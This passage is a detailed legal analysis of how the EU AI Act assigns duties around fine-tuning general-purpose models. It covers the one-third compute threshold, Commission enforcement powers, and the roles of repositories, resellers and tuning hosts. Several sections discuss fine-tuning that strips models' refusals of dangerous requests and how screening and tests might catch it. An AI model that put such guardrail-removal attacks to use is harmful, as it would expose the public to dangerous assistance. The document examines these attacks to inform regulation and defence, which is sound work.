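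Whether tuned copies count as versions of the model matters less before launch than afterwards. Before launch, the provider must consider how easily customers could tune its model into something dangerous either way, because Appendix 1.3.3 lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk. After launch, the provider must monitor the model for changes in risk. If tuned copies count as versions, it has to watch how they behave in use; otherwise, it could focus on the original model and treat customers' models mainly as a source of incident reports.

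### Example: opening tuning for a model already on sale

Suppose a developer that has signed the Chapter released a systemic-risk model in November 2026 and wants to let customers fine-tune it from 1 March 2027. The developer concluded in its Model Report that the risk was acceptable because the model refuses requests for help with chemical weapons and a filter catches most of the answers it gives when it fails to refuse. The report did not discuss fine-tuning because customers could not yet do it.

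Measure 7.6 requires an updated report if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. One example in the measure is a material change in the model's affordances. The developer should update its report because the original relied on refusals that customers will soon be able to remove. The weights will not change on 1 March, and the new service will screen training files and test every tuned model, but the developer cannot know whether these safeguards make up for the removable refusals until it has tested them. The updated report should include the results.

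It is less clear whether the developer must finish the update before 1 March. The measure requires this when "a deliberate change to a model" triggers the update and the provider makes that change available on the market. Opening a tuning service is deliberate, but the developer could argue that it changes the service, not the model. If so, the developer would only have to finish within a reasonable time after becoming aware of the problem. This argument largely fails if customers' tuned copies are versions of the model, because the service exists to produce changed versions and supply them to customers. Finishing before 1 March also fits the Chapter's purpose better, since a later assessment would not stop attacks that happen before it is finished.

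If the developer confirms the updated report on Friday 26 February, it has until 5 March to give the AI Office access. The developer can delay delivery by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risk is acceptable, but does not have to contain the full description of mitigations. The AI Office could therefore receive the details of the fine-tuning safeguards after customers have started using the service.

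The developer would not need an early update if the original report had assumed that an attacker could remove every refusal and had still found the risk acceptable, because opening tuning would not undermine that conclusion. It might still have to run a quick evaluation, because signatories must test their models at trigger points along the lifecycle, which they can define by changes in user access or affordances. If the model is among the developer's most capable on the market, a regular update is due every six months anyway, in this case by May 2027. The developer can skip that update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, but this would be difficult to claim after opening tuning.

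Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission applies this deadline to a model's entire lifecycle, so a developer that opened fine-tuning for such a model in 2026 would appear to keep the extra time. The later deadline applies to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, if it counts as a systemic-risk model at all. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs almost seven months before the deadline.

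### Providers that have not signed the Chapter

Article 55 applies to every provider of a systemic-risk model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the Code. Article 55(2), as activeMind.legal reproduces it, requires providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

The Commission expects these providers to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the measures in the Code. A provider that never tests its safeguards against fine-tuning attacks would have to explain that gap in the comparison, and could do so by pointing to a different method that works equally well. It does not have to write a Model Report in the Code's format or publish a summary under Measure 10.2, so its customers and the public may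 learn even less than they would from a signatory.

A provider can also sign only part of the Code, but must then demonstrate compliance with the rest by other means. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which gives it the same commitments on fine-tuning attacks as a full signatory. A company that signed only the Transparency and Copyright Chapters would not have made those commitments. Meta has not signed the Code, so it would have to demonstrate compliance by other means for any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market.

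According to the guidelines, if a provider stays outside the Code, the AI Office may more often request access to its models to evaluate them. The provider would also find it harder to get a lower fine, because the Commission takes account of commitments that companies have made in codes of practice.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties against both signatories and non-signatories. Its simplest tool is a formal request for documents or information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information needed and the deadline. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission can base a question about fine-tuning safeguards on the provider's duty to mitigate systemic risks. If it needs the information to assess compliance, it could ask for details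 that the Model Report can omit, such as how often the screening accepts harmful files.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works and has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

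These powers would allow a realistic test of a fine-tuning service. The evaluators could tune the weights directly to see how easily the refusals disappear, then submit similar files through the service to see whether the screening stops them. Without logs of the evaluators' activity, the provider would find it harder to recognise the test files and treat them differently. The regulation expressly includes the hosting infrastructure, although a provider might object that the power covers evaluations of models and not of the services around them. Evaluators can also hardly judge the risk of a tunable model without considering how customers tune it.

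Ordering a provider to improve its safeguards is harder. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention Article 55 there. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of such a risk at EU level. It probably could not demand better screening of tuning files merely because a Model Report described the screening poorly. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A restriction could perhaps mean closing the tuning service while leaving the original model on sale.

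In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. It must have preliminary evidence that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101*, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, applies here too. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it would be €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

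The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, ignoring a request for information or measures, refusing access for an evaluation, or answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The last ground does not clearly cover a misleading Model Report, because a signatory submits the report under the Code and not in response to a formal request. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the provider had also breached Article 55, or send a formal request for the same information. If the provider then repeated a false claim about its fine-tuning safeguards, the Commission could fine it for that answer.

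## When does a customer who fine-tunes a model take on the provider's duties?

As the European Commission interprets the AI Act, a customer who fine-tunes a model almost never takes on the provider's duties. A customer normally becomes the provider of the tuned model only if the tuning used more than a third of the original training compute. Even a large job on a fine-tuning service would usually have to be tens of thousands of times larger to reach that threshold. A customer can therefore remove a model's refusals without having to provide documentation under the rules for general-purpose models. A separate rule covers customers who put an AI system to a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants. That rule does not depend on compute, but it applies only from December 2027.

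### The recitals and the Commission's test

No article of the Act says when fine-tuning makes a customer the provider of a general-purpose model. The closest guidance is in two recitals in the preamble. Recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 adds that when someone modifies a model, the provider's duties should be limited to the modification. Neither recital identifies the provider of the new model, and recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

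Hacker and Holweg describe two readings of Recital 109 in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025). It could concern only original providers that update their own models, or it could mean that anyone who modifies a model may become a provider. They favour the wider reading, partly because the recital refers to duties along the value chain, which would make little sense if it concerned only one company. The narrow reading would also let an organisation tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech without anyone having to assess the risks of the result, because the organisation would not be a provider and the original provider would not have done the tuning.

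The European Commission also accepts that a customer can become a provider, but only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This follows the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission uses the one-third rule as an indicative test of whether a change is significant.

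Like any provider, a customer who heavily modifies a model has these duties only if it also places the model on the EU market. The Commission counts even in-house use as placing on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights.

The European Commission has said that it may change its approach as technology and the market evolve, but the rule was still in place in spring 2026. The Commission repeated the rule in an FAQ available in late April. On 1 May, the official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the original version of 18 July 2025.

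### Working out the threshold

Suppose a customer tunes the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 100 million tokens, which would nearly fill the biggest training file that Microsoft accepts. The usual formula gives:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The original training, on 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the customer's job is 50,000 times too small to reach it. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the rule amounts to comparing tokens. The customer would need to train on five trillion tokens, a third of the original number, which would take 50,000 passes through its file.

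Customers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If a customer cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The table applies each threshold to the same 70-billion-parameter model.

| What the customer knows about the original model | Threshold | Tuning tokens needed | How far the 100-million-token job falls short |
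|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 trillion | 50,000 times |
| Compute unknown, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.9 trillion | About 79,000 times |
| Compute unknown, other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 79 billion | About 790 times |

In the last row, a customer that cannot find out how much compute the developer used to train this model faces a threshold 63 times lower than one that can, because the substitute threshold is based on the smallest amount of compute that would normally make a model general-purpose. A developer that keeps its training figures secret therefore lowers the threshold at which its customers become providers. This hardly matters in practice for fine-tuning services, because even the lower threshold of 79 billion tokens would fill about 600 training files of the largest size Microsoft accepts.

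The companies that might exceed the compute threshold are more like AI developers than customers who fine-tune a model. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial stage may have taken 40% of the compute used for OpenAI's o1 model. If another company had done that later training, it would have used two-thirds as much compute as the original developer, twice the one-third threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

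A company can also become a model's provider without tuning it. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use within the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead of the developer. Customers who tune open-weight models should therefore check whether the licence excludes the EU.

### Modifying a systemic-risk model

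If a customer modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold, the European Commission presumes that the modified model carries systemic risk too. The customer must notify the Commission within two weeks, state its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it. It can contest the classification by arguing that its version lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe enough.

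According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation draft would also have made a modifier a provider if its compute, added to the original developer's, took the model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The final guidelines do not include this condition in their section on modifiers.

The omission matters for a model just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the presumption of systemic risk, but the second company used 22% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider. If the original developer had done all the training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. Hacker and Holweg supported the draft condition because it stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting the training. The Commission can still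 designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to find out that the model exists.

### What a new provider must document

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has the four duties in Article 53, limited to what it changed. Its technical documentation covers the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary cover only the data it used for that modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. A modifier that publishes the result under a sufficiently open licence can use the open-source exemption to skip the documentation.

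Whether the modifier must document lost safeguards is less clear. The European Commission's FAQ describes the duty as documenting "the changes made and new training data used". If the model no longer refuses dangerous requests, the better reading is that this is itself a change the modifier must document. Recital 109 mentions new data sources only as an example of what to document, and the documentation for downstream providers must explain the model's limitations. A modifier could still read the duty narrowly and describe only its method and data.

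This helps only if the modifier knows that fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals. Article 53(1)(a) requires the modifier to document its evaluation results, so a test that revealed the loss would belong in the file that the AI Office can request. But Article 53 does not require any particular test of refusals, so a modifier that never ran one would have no such result to report.

The law is much clearer for systemic-risk models. A customer who becomes the provider of one must also meet the duties in Article 55, which the guidelines do not limit to the modification. The customer could hardly assess the model's risk without checking whether its refusals still work. However, very few customers of a fine-tuning service would become the provider of such a model.

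### Who documents the smaller changes?

When a customer's tuning falls below the threshold, the guidelines do not identify anyone who must update the model's documentation. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, warns that this could undermine the Act's transparency aims, because a tuned model can have different biases and risks from the original. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even if it did not make the change.

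Hacker and Holweg object that the original provider often does not know about the fine-tuning, and sometimes is not allowed to know. Their objection is convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change in private. It is weaker when the original provider runs the fine-tuning service, because it then receives the training file and runs the tuned model. It is also uncertain whether the customer of such a service counts as the one who modified the model.

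Even if Orrick is right, the original provider would update only the documentation of its general model, and the Code's form for that documentation has no field for tuning safeguards. A company that buys a tuned model from another business could therefore receive full documentation of the original and nothing about the tuning, so it would have to ask for test results in its contract. For systemic-risk models, it matters more whether customers' tuned copies count as versions of the provider's model.

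### Why compute is a poor measure of lost safeguards

Compute measures the amount of training but not its effect on the model. If each of the ten harmful examples that weakened Gemma-2-2B's refusals had 200 tokens, one pass through all ten would take about 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP, less than a billionth of the lowest substitute threshold. A compute threshold low enough to cover this job would also cover practically every other tuning job.

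Compute can also understate gains in capability. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a model after its initial training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A customer could therefore stay far below a third of the original compute while making a model significantly more capable, which is one of the Commission's own grounds for treating a modifier as a provider.

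A numerical threshold also lets companies avoid the duties by staying just below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of how companies might avoid the AI Act's burdens without breaking it, cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. A company planning a very large modification therefore has good reason to stop at 32% of the original compute, just below the threshold. This is a minor problem for fine-tuning services, though, because their customers use far less compute than that.

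The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but prefers it because a company can estimate it fairly easily and express it as a single number. It also expects a modification that meets the threshold to use a lot of new data, which would make a separate copyright policy and training summary worthwhile. The threshold is relative to the original model because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, a customer tuning a large model would become a provider with less data than one tuning a small model.

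The threshold is set so high mainly to spare smaller companies. According to the European Commission, it lets the "vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. This is a strong argument against giving every customer who fine-tunes a model a provider's duties. An accountancy firm that tunes a model to write letters should not need a copyright policy and a public training summary. But the argument does not justify exempting the firm from every duty when its model stops refusing harmful requests. A short test and a record of the results would cost far less than full provider status, but the guidelines have no intermediate category that would require them.

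The one-third rule is only indicative, so the AI Office might in principle treat a customer as a provider after much less fine-tuning, but other parts of the Commission's guidance make this unlikely. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and a very capable model that has stopped refusing requests about chemical weapons arguably meets it. However, the Commission expressly allows exceptions in both directions to its compute criterion for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and it includes no such exceptions for modifiers. Its FAQ states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A fine also requires intent or negligence, so the Commission would find it difficult to fine a customer that had relied on its published figure.

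### Judging a modification by its effects

The Commission could have based its test on how a model behaves after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to assess a change. One measures behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. The other uses proxies, such as the compute and data used for the change. Outside researchers wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position, but the European Commission (2025) notes that the series it belongs to informed the guidelines.

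Comparing a model's answers before and after tuning could directly detect lost refusals if the questions included harmful requests. A model that refused 90 of 100 such requests before tuning and five afterwards would clearly have changed, however much compute the tuning used. But someone would have to test every tuned model before anyone knew who its provider was. On a developer-run service, the company already runs safety tests on each model, so the extra work might be small. Testing would be much harder for a customer that tunes a downloaded model and has no one to run the tests.

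Hacker and Holweg propose combining the two approaches by keeping the one-third threshold and adding a structured check of the possible consequences for everyone affected. If the check reveals major risks, the modifier would become a provider even if it used very little compute. The table compares their classification with the Commission's rule.

| Modification | Provider under Hacker and Holweg's test? | Provider under the one-third rule? |
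|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions for the model | No, unless they create a major risk | No |
| Access to an outside collection of documents | Usually not, but possibly with sensitive sources such as nuclear safety data | No |
| Light tuning on a small dataset | No, unless the check reveals a major risk | No |
| Tuning on biased or risky data | Yes, even with little compute | Only above a third |
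| Changing the weights to disable refusals or filters | Yes, unless there is compelling mitigation | Only above a third |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Usually | Only above a third |

This test would in principle apply to a customer who deliberately removes a model's refusals, but a malicious one is unlikely to carry out the check honestly, so the test would mainly give authorities grounds to act afterwards. For honest customers, much depends on how they do the check. Hacker and Holweg suggest that well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns, but Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safety training. A customer that considered only whether its data looked risky could miss this effect.

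Hacker and Holweg also recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results, which would work better here. The comparison would show accidental losses as well as deliberate ones. Customers of a hosted service normally have the necessary access to the original model, but they may lack a suitable set of tests.

Hacker and Holweg also recognise that a provider's full duties are too heavy for many modifiers. They recommend that lawmakers create lighter ones. Those who make substantial changes would assess the risks in advance, while other modifiers would analyse the likely consequences internally and keep a record. Small companies could use templates. A business customer could then ask for these records, though the proposal doesn't include a right to see them.

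### Placing the duty on the original developer

Williams and colleagues doubt that rules for modifiers should come first. Modifiers are numerous and range from individuals to multinationals. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Regulating all modifiers would burden small companies most.

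They suggest that any criterion for choosing which modifiers to regulate should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. The one-third rule is easy to measure and certainly not too broad, but it is a poor proxy for lost safeguards. One of their alternatives would do better. It uses the developer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough in given conditions. A modifier would come under regulation only if its changes meant that those conditions no longer held. If the safety case relied on refusals, removing them would count, however small the modification. The modifier would have to see the safety case to know this, so the rule would only work if the developer disclosed it.

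For the near term, they recommend that rules for original developers include measures against risky modifications. A developer might have to test what customers could do to its model, vet them before allowing certain kinds of tuning, monitor jobs for weapons-related data, or cap the compute customers can use. One of their examples is a cap at 10% of the original training compute. Most of these safeguards are already used voluntarily by some fine-tuning services, and a legal duty to have them would give regulators a clear reason to ask how they work.

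This approach suits a developer-run service because one company can check thousands of customers' files. It would be much less effective for open-weight models, whose developers cannot see what others do with them. Developers might also forbid useful tuning to protect themselves. Williams and colleagues therefore want governments to issue voluntary guidance as well, and to be ready to regulate a limited group of modifiers if they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

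SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have assigned duties to customers who fine-tune a model based on how much compute and money they used. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these models with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties. Below either threshold, the tuned copy would have counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it.

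SB 1047's threshold would have been 30% of the original compute for a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, close to the Commission's third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much. The threshold was still about 700,000 times the compute needed for the 100-million-token job, so the bill would not have made ordinary fine-tuning customers responsible either. Its advantage was that someone would have remained responsible for small changes. That burden would have fallen on developers, including those that published their weights and could not control what others did with them.

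### Changing or repurposing a high-risk AI system

The AI Act has a test based on the effects of a change, but it applies to AI systems, not to models. A system is the finished product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk.

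Hacker and Holweg explain that, under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the original assessment of the system did not cover it and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. The amount of compute used is irrelevant, so an employer that tunes a purchased applicant-ranking system on its own hiring records could become the provider after even a small amount of tuning, if it made the system less accurate or more biased. If the seller had expected customers to tune the system and had assessed this in advance, the employer would probably not become the provider. This gives sellers a reason to examine and document the effects of tuning before they offer it.

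A customer can change a system's purpose without fine-tuning it. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company whose human resources department uses ChatGPT for an initial screening of a few candidates immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems can be hard to determine, which makes it harder for companies to notice when they have become providers.

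The new provider then has to manage the system's risks, prepare technical documentation and have the system assessed for conformity with the Act. These steps could reveal information about fine-tuning that the model rules leave undisclosed, such as how the tuning changed the system's error rates for different groups of applicants. They may still reveal little about whether the tuned model stopped refusing harmful requests. For example, the provider might not test whether a recruitment tool would explain how to make a nerve agent, because that has little to do with the tool's intended purpose. The provider may also need information from the model's supplier, and Article 25(4) sets separate rules for supplier agreements.

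The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. An employer that fine-tunes an applicant-ranking system in December 2026 therefore has almost a year before Article 25(1) could make it a provider.

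## Do platforms that host or tune other companies' models owe any disclosure in the EU?

Usually they do not. The AI Act's transparency duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, and storing, reselling or tuning another company's model rarely makes a company a provider. Two other rules may still require hosts to share some information, though neither mentions fine-tuning safeguards. A host whose customers build high-risk AI systems will have to agree with them in writing on what information it gives them, in most cases from December 2027. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires many hosts to publish yearly reports on the content they remove or restrict.

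### Model repositories

In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a company that develops a general-purpose model and uploads it to someone else's repository is the provider, rather than the repository's operator. The first upload for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, so the developer's duties apply from then on.

The repository is also not an importer or distributor of the bare models it hosts. EU product rules often give some duties to importers and distributors, which pass on goods that others have made, but the AI Act applies these roles only to AI systems. The definition of an importer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, for instance, covers someone who places "an AI system" on the market. Hugging Face also hosts finished applications, called Spaces, and could be a distributor of some of those, but a distributor's duties concern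 high-risk systems.

Many of the people who upload models owe nothing either. Under the Act, a model is only made available on the market if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. A student who publishes a tuned model as a hobby is probably not acting commercially. A business that uploads a tuned model is, but it isn't the provider of that version if its changes stayed below the one-third threshold. A repository can therefore offer a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, without anyone having to document how it differs from the original.

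### Cloud resellers

A reseller normally meets neither part of the definition of a provider. Microsoft, for example, did not develop GPT-4o and offers it for tuning as an OpenAI model. The Commission also considers a model placed on the market when its developer first supplies it to another company in the EU. OpenAI would therefore be the provider even if European customers could only get the model through Microsoft.

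It is less clear whether a reseller becomes the provider of a licensed model by selling it under its own brand. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, links market placement to the provider's name or trademark, which might suggest that rebranding is enough. But a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and a reseller that only changes the name has done neither. Article 25(1) makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its name on the system, but the Act has no equivalent rule for models. A reseller that commissions a new model from another company and markets it as its own is the provider, because it had the model developed.

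Microsoft's signature of the Code of Practice covers the models it provides, not its screening of the files customers use to tune OpenAI's models. If the model carries systemic risk, the AI Office might still learn about that screening from the original developer. A developer that has signed the Code and relies on a reseller's screening has to describe that screening in the Model Report, which it can do only if the reseller tells it enough. The AI Act does not give developers a right to this information, so those that want it should probably secure it in the licence contract.

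### When the developer has excluded the EU

When a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the company that builds the model into an AI system for that market becomes the provider. It is unclear whether a host that only offers the model for tuning has built a system.

The provider might then be the host's customer. Suppose an American host lets a Dutch company tune a model whose developer has excluded it from the EU market, and the Dutch company uses it to build a travel assistant. When the assistant goes on sale in the EU, the Dutch company becomes the provider of the model. Its duties are much heavier than those of a customer that crosses the one-third threshold, because they are not limited to its own changes and would include publishing a summary of training data it has never seen.

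The host could become the provider instead if it offers the model to people in the EU as part of a finished product, such as a chatbot on its website. If it offers only an interface for tuning and running the model, the guidelines do not clearly identify a provider until a customer builds something. Before uploading any data, customers should therefore ask the host whether the developer permits use in the EU.

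### Open-weight tuning hosts

A tuning host is harder to classify than a reseller because it runs the training itself. In one of the Commission's examples, a company that has another company develop a model for it and then markets that model is the provider. By analogy, a host that tunes a model for a customer is a contractor, and the customer would be the provider if anyone were. But the Commission also considers who controls the weights when it decides who modified a model, so the host could count as the modifier if the customer never receives them.

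This uncertainty rarely matters, because an ordinary fine-tuning job falls so far below the one-third threshold that neither company becomes a provider. Running thousands of jobs does not seem to bring a host closer to the threshold, since each job normally produces a separate model for a separate customer.

A company that only rents out computing power is even further from being a provider, since it doesn't choose the model or run the training. A host that tunes models on its own initiative and sells them under its own name is closer, but it too must cross the threshold to count as one. The table shows the likely result for each kind of business.

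| What the company does | Likely provider | What the company owes under Article 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a model that its developer uploaded | The developer | Nothing |
| Offers tuning of another company's closed model | The developer | Nothing |
| Orders a new general-purpose model and markets it under its own name | The company | All four duties |
| Rents out computing power for tuning | The original developer, for the original model only | Nothing |
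| Tunes a published model for a customer, below the one-third rule | The original developer, for the original model only | Nothing |
| Tunes a published model above the one-third rule and markets it under its own name | The company | The four duties, limited to its changes |
| Sells a product in the EU built on a model whose developer has excluded the EU | The company | All four duties, for the whole model |

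### Example: a tuned model without a provider

A laboratory supply company in Lyon wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about handling chemicals. It sends a host 20 million tokens of old correspondence, which the host uses to tune the open-weight 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. The tuning takes about 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The one-third threshold is 250,000 times higher, so neither the host nor the company becomes a provider.

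The correspondence contains many frank answers about hazardous substances, and after tuning, the model answers some questions about toxic gases that it used to refuse. Nobody has noticed this, because the host tests only for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm.

The original developer still has duties, but none of them concerns the host's tuning. If the developer qualifies for the open-source exemption, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used itself. It does not need a representative in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere, so the Lyon company may have nobody in Europe to ask. If the developer's licence is too restrictive for the exemption, it must also prepare documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, but that documentation describes the model before the host tuned it.

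The model is below the threshold for systemic risk. If it had been above, the developer would have lost the exemption and would have had to assess how easily others could remove the model's refusals, but would still not have known about the job in Lyon.

The Lyon company must make clear to its customers that they are talking to an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, but it does not cover what the chatbot will or won't refuse. The host owes nothing under the rules for models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's power to demand information under Article 91 is directed at providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office could therefore question the original developer, which knows nothing about the tuning, but would need another legal basis to question the host.

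### Written agreements for high-risk systems

The result would be different if the Lyon company were building a high-risk AI system. Article 25(4) requires the provider of such a system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, adds AI models to the list of things supplied. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says that the article covers suppliers as well as companies with a formal role in a high-risk system. Recital 88 mentions suppliers of services for training, retraining and testing models, a description that fits a tuning host well.

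A software company might have a host tune a model to rank job applicants. The company would need to know whether the host's screening removed any examples from its training file, because that could skew the ranking. It would also need the results of the host's tests and a warning before the host replaces the underlying model. High-risk systems must be able to withstand tampering with their training data, so the company could ask how the host protects uploaded files. It would struggle to argue that it needs to know whether the model still refuses questions about chemical weapons. Recital 88 also protects suppliers' trade secrets, so the host could withhold its exact screening thresholds.

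The agreement is a private contract that the customer can read and an authority might see during an inspection, but nobody has to publish it. The article also leaves the details to the two companies, so a large host could offer everyone the same standard terms. The original text allows the AI Office to recommend model terms for these contracts, which could include a short list of tests before and after tuning. That would help small customers that cannot negotiate.

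The duty works less well for models that people download for free. The original text exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires the developer of an open-weight model to make an agreement with every company that uses the model in a high-risk system, including companies the developer doesn't know about. A model repository could also count as a supplier, although its operator often knows little more about the model than what the uploader has written. These cases illustrate CERRE's point that real value chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act.

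Article 25(4) will matter only once the rules for high-risk systems apply, which is from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. According to Mondaq, the rules will cover systems already in service on that date only if their design later changes significantly. A company that starts using its ranking system in November 2027 might therefore have no right to an agreement until it makes such a change. It is unclear whether tuning the model again would count as one.

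### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by its users, at their request. A model repository fits this definition. The DSA does not mention AI models, but nothing in the definition limits "information" to text, images or video. An uploaded model therefore probably counts as content, though this is not settled. According to Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act*, the relationship between the DSA and the AI Act should become clearer as the AI Act takes effect.

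Hosting services must report publicly on their content moderation at least once a year, unless they are small businesses. The report covers complaints about illegal content, how the service responded, and the content it restricted on its own initiative. It must also describe any automated moderation tools and give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate.

A repository has to sort these figures by the type of illegal content or the rule that the user broke, not by file type, so it can comply without stating how many of the removed items were models. It is unclear whether any repository publishes that number separately. The number would also reveal little about models that have lost their refusals, because a model that answers dangerous questions is not illegal for that reason alone, and a repository would normally remove it only if its own terms prohibited such models.

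The DSA might be more useful for fine-tuning services. A customer uploads a training file, the service stores it, and an automated tool checks it against the service's terms. This resembles content moderation under the DSA, which includes detecting information that violates a service's terms and is not limited to public posts. If the definition applies, the service would have to publish indicators of how often its screening makes mistakes, which no other EU rule clearly requires. The service could fairly object that it mainly provides computing and stores the file only to run the job. But cloud storage is a standard example of hosting, and some services keep customers' files for reuse.

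Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, which gives hosts of image models another reason to examine what customers do. According to Mondaq, the ban also covers placing a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. A host that lets customers tune an image model on photos of a real person, and then runs the result in its own application, could fall under this rule. It would not have to publish its safeguards, but it would want good records of them in case an authority asked.

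### What uploaders write about the AI Act

Model repositories have no duty to check whether uploaders comply with the AI Act, so what uploaders disclose on their own matters. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face for references to the Act. They collected data on all public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission could start fining providers. These included about 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces.

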